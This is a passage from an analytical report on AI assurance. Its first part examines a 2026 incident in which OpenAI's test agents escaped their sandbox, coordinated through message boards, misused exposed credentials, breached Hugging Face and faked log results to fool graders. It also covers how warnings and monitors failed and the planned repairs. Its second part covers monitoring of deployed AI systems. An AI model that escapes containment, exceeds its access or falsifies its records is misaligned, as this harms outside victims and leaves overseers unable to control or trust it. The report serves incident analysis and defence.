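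Pausing the tests would have done little harm. If a pause does harm *c* and letting a real escape continue does harm *H*, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape exceeds *c*/*H*. If an escape does a hundred times as much harm as losing a day of testing, a 1% chance is enough, and after what the responders had found, the chance was surely higher than that. Their observation was accurate, but they apparently had no threshold for deciding when to act on it.

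The warning in late May came 46 days before the compromise of Hugging Face. In unrelated training runs that month, OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack.

The delay may also have made the research model worse. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available, and training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around obstacles in this way. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run that contributed to the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Nobody was tracking that rate at the time. A cumulative-sum rule with an alarm level could have triggered a warning without relying on one person's judgement.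 OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### A repair that closed one route

On 5 July OpenAI went further, taking the server offline, saving its storage for investigators and revoking the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the server without the weaknesses the agents had used, and reported the main one to the software's developer. The new server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and three hours later an agent reached an outside website.

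The repair removed the weaknesses but not the agents' reasons for looking for them. Many agents still had impossible tasks, they still persisted for days, and they could still find each other's traces on a shared server. The rebuild had erased their message board, but by the evening of 8 July they had built a new one. OpenAI's leaders in charge of incident response treated a problem with the agents' behaviour as a server problem because, at the time of the repair, they either did not know about the old message board or did not see why it mattered, although the responders had identified it eight days earlier.

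There was also little evidence that the repair worked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, but a server that let 63% of attempts through would still block three in a row about 5% of the time.

The scale of the testing made a small weakness dangerous. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents at once. Suppose each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 − e⁻², or 86%, and that agent can then tell the others. Engineers should therefore judge a test environment by the chance that any agent escapes during the whole experiment, because the chance for a single agent can be low even when an escape is likely.

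### A victim that could not identify the intruder

Hugging Face could see which accounts and credentials the intruder had used, but nothing marked the traffic as coming from OpenAI's agents. An agent identifier might have done so, if the agents had been unable to remove it. The agents had also routed part of the attack through someone else's cloud account. Hugging Face's investigation did turn up the name of OpenAI's package server, but that alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

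OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. By then it had known for twelve days that its agents had taken over a server, and for more than seven weeks that some had reached the internet. It could have searched its records for traffic to Hugging Face that same day.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and the same outside account appeared in its investigation. Once the companies began comparing their findings, they made the match in less than a day. A laboratory that tests hacking agents could make it a rule to search its logs whenever a company that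 its agents might have reached reports a break-in. This would not need a universal system of identifiers or a new law.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. By their own checks, this covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

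Their investigation covered what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. It did not cover the events in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, or OpenAI's response and planned repairs. So the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, with some checking by CrowdStrike, a security firm OpenAI hired. No independent investigator has yet published an explanation of why competent responders let the test continue on 27 June, which is what other companies would find most useful to know.

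METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR also admits that, while editing, it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, which is a weakness of voluntary access.

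The transcripts were too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably. The researchers saw no sign that it lied but could not rule it out. Using a different developer's model for a second reading would have reduced the risk.

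METR also found that agents had altered the records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, by faking results. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but its search missed at least one that it knew about from elsewhere. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts can both be true if those monitors read a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI did not observe the same cases. This discrepancy needs to be resolved because OpenAI's new monitoring depends on those logs.

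Every method of tracing a failure depends on an accurate log. Chaining the entries with hashes would not have helped here, because the entries were false when they were written. Investigators need to compare the log with a second record that the agent can't alter, such as network traffic logged outside the test environment. It also matters when a record is copied. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, but cannot rule it out.

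### Whether anyone had to be told

An official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and nobody had stolen a model's weights. The only reporting category that might fit covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The agents did plan deception, but in the cases METR saw the target was an automated scorer rather than people, and the law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI, a research group on AI law, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

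OpenAI once opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Evidently a state can investigate an incident that nobody had to report, but only if the state hears about it, and in this case it could read OpenAI's own disclosure.

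OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the AI Act required a report of this incident but may not require a report of the next one. DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. Lawyers could dispute whether stolen code and credentials amount to "serious harm to property". The intrusion fits more easily into the category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which the code of practice adds.

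An escape that harms no outsider is harder to fit under either. On 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of an internal server, but the later attack had not yet reached any outside company. A report then could have prompted someone to ask whether testing should resume, six days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A reporting law should cover near misses like this one.

In October the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had entered three organizations' systems during testing. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Citing Bloomberg's sources, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open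 in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. The exemption makes much less sense for an experiment that leads to a break-in at another company than for one that stays in the laboratory. A court might also consider that some of the agents ran on a model already on sale.

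### The repair plan and how to test it

OpenAI plans to isolate its test environments more strongly, increase monitoring, change its training, and make its incident response clearer. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, and two independent layers of network controls must enforce this. Other models will review agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and alert staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

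The most important change reverses the burden of proof. If the new monitors raise a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would have stopped the run on 27 June, because the alert was real. But the rule applies to the monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the alerts in June and July came from other tools. OpenAI is still developing broader rules that are meant to cover security signals as well.

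OpenAI reports that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI improved its detection methods with this incident in mind. The new monitoring also addresses only part of the problem, since staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Research tests often run without these. A 100-fold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack would still have left seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that let the others in.

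A better test would be to plant realistic escape attempts without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long it takes someone to stop the run. If 300 attempts were all caught, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. OpenAI could repeat the exercise with one layer of protection switched off at a time, to check that the others are independent. Some of the attempts should involve agents that don't write down their plans, because the agents in July openly described their cheating in their reasoning and later ones may not.

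The test should also check that stopping a model stops every copy. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still running.

OpenAI should publish how many severe alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause and how many turn out to be false. If nearly all are false, staff will learn to dismiss them within the 30 minutes. An outside investigator should then examine a sample of the dismissed alerts, with access to the transcripts and the staff who made the decisions.

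## Why most systems in use cannot support continuous assurance

OpenAI could reconstruct the July 2026 intrusion because it had built the models, run the tests and kept the logs. A bank or hospital that uses an AI system usually has only part of that kind of evidence. One company owns the model, another has built a product on it, and the people who find out whether its answers were right may work for neither company.

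### What practitioners told NIST

The US standards institute NIST collected the obstacles in its report AI 800-4, published in March 2026. For the report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the results of both by theme.

They distinguish six kinds of monitoring. A hospital with a sepsis model would check whether the model still catches cases (functionality), whether its scores arrive on time (operations), whether nurses understand and use them (human factors), whether anyone can tamper with them (security), whether their use is lawful (compliance), and how the model affects society more widely (large-scale impacts). Some obstacles apply to all six: a lack of agreed methods, poor visibility into models and other companies' incidents, rapidly changing technology,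 weak incentives, and too little money and expertise.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them. That fits the review by Naveed and colleagues, who found that methods for monitoring accuracy and drift are more mature than those for monitoring responsible use.

The NIST report shows which problems specialists worry about, but not how many organizations have them. The comments are anonymous, many participants came because they already worked on monitoring, and nobody checked their accounts against a sample of deployed systems.

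### What outsiders have counted

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no public information on outside testing. Customers often can't watch an agent closely either. Ten agents show a detailed record of their actions, but 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reaches a usage limit. Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, though some of the other 22 may have had unpublished incidents.

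*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 criteria for what they disclose. On average, the developers met 43% of the criteria on monitoring after release, 29% of those on the model's impact and 25% of those on usage data. IBM met all seven monitoring criteria, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the criteria were new and some of the others were stricter, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

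In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. California has required frontier developers to report some incidents since January 2026, so this has probably changed.

The compulsory reports on AI medical devices are often too incomplete to learn much from. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The reporting form also has only three types of event (malfunction, injury and death), and a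 gradual loss of accuracy for one group of patients doesn't fit any of them well.

According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events. The rest may be safe, or their users may not have noticed or reported failures.

Most of these figures measure what companies publish, and a company can monitor its system closely without publishing anything. But a deployer can't base its own assurance on evidence it never sees.

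### No claim to check

A company that buys a chatbot to "help customers" has not set a specific performance requirement that monitoring could test. If the chatbot gives wrong answers 6% of the time, nobody can say whether that breaches the requirement, so the easiest response is to keep using it. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline and what the plan was for responding to anomalies.

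The contract could include a one-page schedule that names the task, the measure, the threshold and the person who acts. For example, it might require correct answers to 97% of refund questions, measured on 300 random cases a month, and have the head of customer service suspend the chatbot below 94%. A chatbot that really is 97% accurate would fall below 94% by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. At five minutes a case, checking takes 25 hours a month. The larger burden falls on the seller, because the customer can enforce a stated number.

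The change control plans that the FDA approves for medical devices come closest to what continuous assurance requires. Seven of the 13 developers in the transparency index publish risk thresholds, but these concern whether a model is too dangerous to release. A shop could not use them to judge whether a model answers refund questions well enough.

### Outcomes that never reach the provider

A hospital learns which patients had sepsis, but the model's provider learns this only if somebody sends back the results. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Ground truth often arrives weeks after the decision, by which time nobody is responsible for sending it to the provider.

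One deployer often has too few cases to detect a fault. Suppose an update lowers the share of sepsis cases that a model catches from 80% to 70%. A hospital with 40 sepsis cases a month would expect the model to catch 28 instead of 32, but a model still catching 80% on average would catch 28 or fewer in about 9% of months. If fifty such hospitals combined their results, they would expect 1,400 catches instead of 1,600. Chance alone would rarely shift that total by more than 40, so the fault would be obvious within a month.

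The contract could therefore require each hospital to send the provider monthly counts of sepsis cases, cases the model caught and false alarms, broken down by model version. The hospitals would have to agree on a definition of sepsis and pay someone to apply it. The four health systems that validated Epic's second model did this work once, for a study. Waymo doesn't need a reporting agreement because it operates its own cars and learns about most crashes directly.

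### Evidence split between companies

HubSpot, which makes business software, lets customers build agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent as a joint product in which neither side fully sees the other's part. If an agent sends a customer the wrong price, HubSpot may have the record of its actions and OpenAI the record of the model's output. Only the sales team at the company using the agent knows the right price.

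When employees use AI services through personal accounts, their employer has no logs and may not know that the services are in use.

A workable contract would list the records each party keeps, give every request a shared identifier, and set a deadline for handing over the relevant records after an incident. The engineering would cost little, but the parties are likely to worry most that the records will reveal trade secrets or show that one of them was at fault.

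Alternatively, one company can control the whole system. OpenAI supplies both the model and the software around it for ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use the agent. ChatGPT Agent was also the only one of the 30 agents in the index to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. But if one company controlled each agent in this way, customers would depend on a few large companies to check their own systems.

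### Models that change without the deployer's knowledge

A deployer can test a model in March and be using a different one in April under the same name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, in which the model stays the same but the provider changes its filters, settings or infrastructure, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model. In both cases the provider alone decides on the change, and the deployer's earlier audit may no longer apply.

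Some providers announce such changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Other changes are found only if someone looks for them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities the models gave to the next word. It found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services (15%). When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details, and one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

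*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked whether an outsider could link nine providers' published safety tests to the models they serve.

| What the provider offers | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model versions | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A list showing which version each general name refers to | 2 |
| Safety results tied to a version that customers can call | 1, in part |
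| A way to verify that the model served is the one tested | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's developer service offers a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI doesn't say in the report which dated version produced the results. One person did the scoring for the study, though a second checked the evidence.

Deployers can ask for a contract that requires the provider to keep the version fixed, give notice of any change to filters or standing instructions, and run the old and new versions side by side long enough to compare them. This is expensive for the provider, which has to keep old models on scarce hardware. It can also delay safety repairs, so the contract should allow the provider to make urgent repairs first and give notice afterwards.

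Replicate, a company that hosts models, already has the main technical piece. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the version matching the hash. Pinning the version also isn't enough. In the Claude routing fault of 2025, the model had not changed, so its version number would have looked normal throughout.

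Deployers can also watch for changes themselves. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* costs about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 for an earlier method, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't give. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's output. It finds prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can greatly alter how often each one appears. It matched the accuracy of methods with more access to the model, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best output-only method.

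Both methods show that something has changed, but not whether the model got worse. A hospital could run one of them every hour and repeat the resource-intensive test on past patients only when that method raises an alarm.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar division of effort for providers. Providers would fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its capabilities or in what it refuses to do, update its documentation after a measurable drift in its answers, and only log a notice after adding a new filter or standing instruction. They accept that providers could tune their models to the test prompts, which is a good reason to keep some of the prompts secret.

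### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights for download, it can't observe most of the model's use. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a better version, but it can't make users install that version and often doesn't know whom to warn. Users can also retrain the model for purposes that the developer forbids.

Downloadable models nevertheless solve some of the other problems. A hospital that runs its own copy decides when the model changes and keeps all the logs, which puts it in a better position than most customers of a closed model.

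Many organizations, however, use a downloadable model through a hosting company, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes involved such models. Hosts may also save money by storing the weights at lower precision (with fewer digits), which can affect the answers. Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied, Together AI, publishes the precision it uses for each model. Customers of the other six may be using a model that the host can change without notice and whose developer can't see how they use it.

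Developers could at least offer a mailing list for safety warnings and an address for reports, both of which cost little. A licence could also require large commercial users to report serious incidents, but developers would struggle to enforce that requirement, and it might drive away users who chose a downloadable model for privacy. IBM met all seven monitoring criteria in the transparency index even though it releases its model's weights, so a developer can open channels for reports without controlling every copy. IBM still has to rely on deployers to use those channels.

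### Privacy promises and deleted logs

In 2025, Anthropic deleted its logs after 30 days by default. If a hospital learns its patients' outcomes after two months, a provider with that policy no longer has the records to compare them with.

Companies have good reasons to delete data. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a company that keeps those conversations can leak them. Privacy law and promises to business customers may also prevent a provider from sharing logs. Removing names doesn't always protect users, because the time and details of an agent's actions can reveal who was using it. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research on attacks that re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

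The provider and the hospital can store the text of conversations separately from the technical record. The provider would keep the request identifier, the model version and the filter settings for several years, but delete the text. The hospital would keep the text with the patient's file, which it has to protect anyway. After an incident, the two could match the relevant entries without the provider having stored years of medical conversations. This requires some storage and coordination, and it fails if the hospital deletes the text.

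Pooling results without sharing records, as in the validation of Epic's second model, works well for counting errors but less well for investigating why a single strange answer occurred.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. But they may not recognize an incident until after they have deleted the logs. An easy improvement would be to suspend deletion of the relevant records, with the user's consent, as soon as someone makes a credible complaint.

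### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose monitoring a shared sepsis model costs a hospital £50,000 a year and reveals a fault that would have cost each of 100 hospitals £20,000. A hospital that pays for the monitoring alone loses £30,000, even though the group avoids £2 million in costs. Each hospital would do best if another one paid, so perhaps none of them will. If they split the bill, each pays £500 to avoid a £20,000 loss.

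According to participants in NIST's workshops, providers have little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for. The harm may also fall on people outside the contract. For example, a job applicant rejected by a faulty model has no way to buy better monitoring. For agents, monitoring may also mean using a slightly weaker model or paying more to run it, because some methods depend on the agent's reasoning staying readable.

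The provider could include shared monitoring in the price for every customer, or a group of buyers could demand it together. Everyone who benefits would then share the cost, including customers who would prefer a cheaper product. There is some evidence that buyers can influence providers in this way. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions because they take on some of the model's risks. But Amazon, which the index places in the same group, scored only 39, and four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

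A voluntary contract probably won't be enough to ensure monitoring for harm to outsiders, because neither party bears the loss. Someone has to require the monitoring, as the FDA does when it makes manufacturers report patient injuries.

### Penalties for those who look

Suppose one company's model fails 10 times a year and its monitoring catches 9 of the failures. A competitor's model fails 50 times, but its monitoring catches only 5. A customer who compares incident reports will choose the competitor. The first company has also produced more evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit and triggered more reporting deadlines.

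Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two medical devices with the most reports are the worst, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

Providers can also penalize outsiders who test their systems. Six of the nine providers in the *Silent Updates* study have terms that prohibit benchmarking or that they could use against it. Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and Anthropic's concerns reportedly included benchmarking.

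Deployers should insist on a contract term that lets them and an evaluator they choose test the model and publish the results. Providers can reasonably ask for advance notice of dangerous findings and forbid using the tests to copy the model. Three of the nine providers already allow outside benchmarking, so such a term is commercially possible.

Safe harbours can protect companies that report their own failures, but buyers and regulators also need to interpret the reports differently. They could plant known failures and measure what share each company detects. In the example above, the first company would detect 90% and the second 10%, which would reverse their ranking.

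### When continuous assurance is not worth the effort

Many uses of AI don't justify continuous assurance. If a tool suggests subject lines for a company's newsletter, a bad suggestion does little harm, and an editor can see the problem immediately. If a small company had to produce an assurance case, carry out monthly sampling and name a safety officer, it would probably drop the tool or fill in the forms without reading them.

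Paperwork can also hinder real checks. A participant in NIST's workshops described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Others warned that staff measure whatever is easiest, and that a measure becomes less informative once people have to meet a target for it. For example, a dashboard that tracks response times can stay green every week while the answers get worse.

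The usual reply is that effort should follow risk. If a system fails *f* times a year, each day of undetected failure does harm *h*, and monitoring shortens detection from *T*₀ to *T*₁ days, then the yearly benefit is

*B* = *f* × *h* × (*T*₀ − *T*₁).

Suppose the newsletter tool fails twice a year, each failure costs £5 a day while it lasts, and monitoring would catch each one 60 days sooner. Monitoring would then save £600 a year, which could be less than the cost of a day or two of paid work. If a sepsis model fails once a year and the failure does £2,000 of harm a day, catching it 60 days sooner would prevent £120,000 of harm a year, enough to justify a £50,000 programme.

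A company should stop collecting a measurement if no possible value would lead anyone to restrict, repair or investigate the system, because collecting it doesn't help end failures sooner.

The provider often doesn't know *h*, because the same chatbot may help a restaurant write menus and a nurse check a dose. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-4, lists whether monitoring should depend on risk as an open question. For general-purpose systems, a sensible answer requires at least rough information about who uses them and for what, which is the information developers disclose least. The deployer usually knows its own use better, so it should set the level of effort and tell the provider when the stakes are high.

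People also find new uses for a system. An employee may start asking the newsletter tool to draft safety warnings, and nobody will reconsider the risk unless someone is responsible for noticing. Even a low-risk system should therefore have a named owner, a record of the version in use, an address for complaints and a way to switch it off. Setting these up takes a few hours, but not every product makes it possible. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent for four of the 30 agents in their index.
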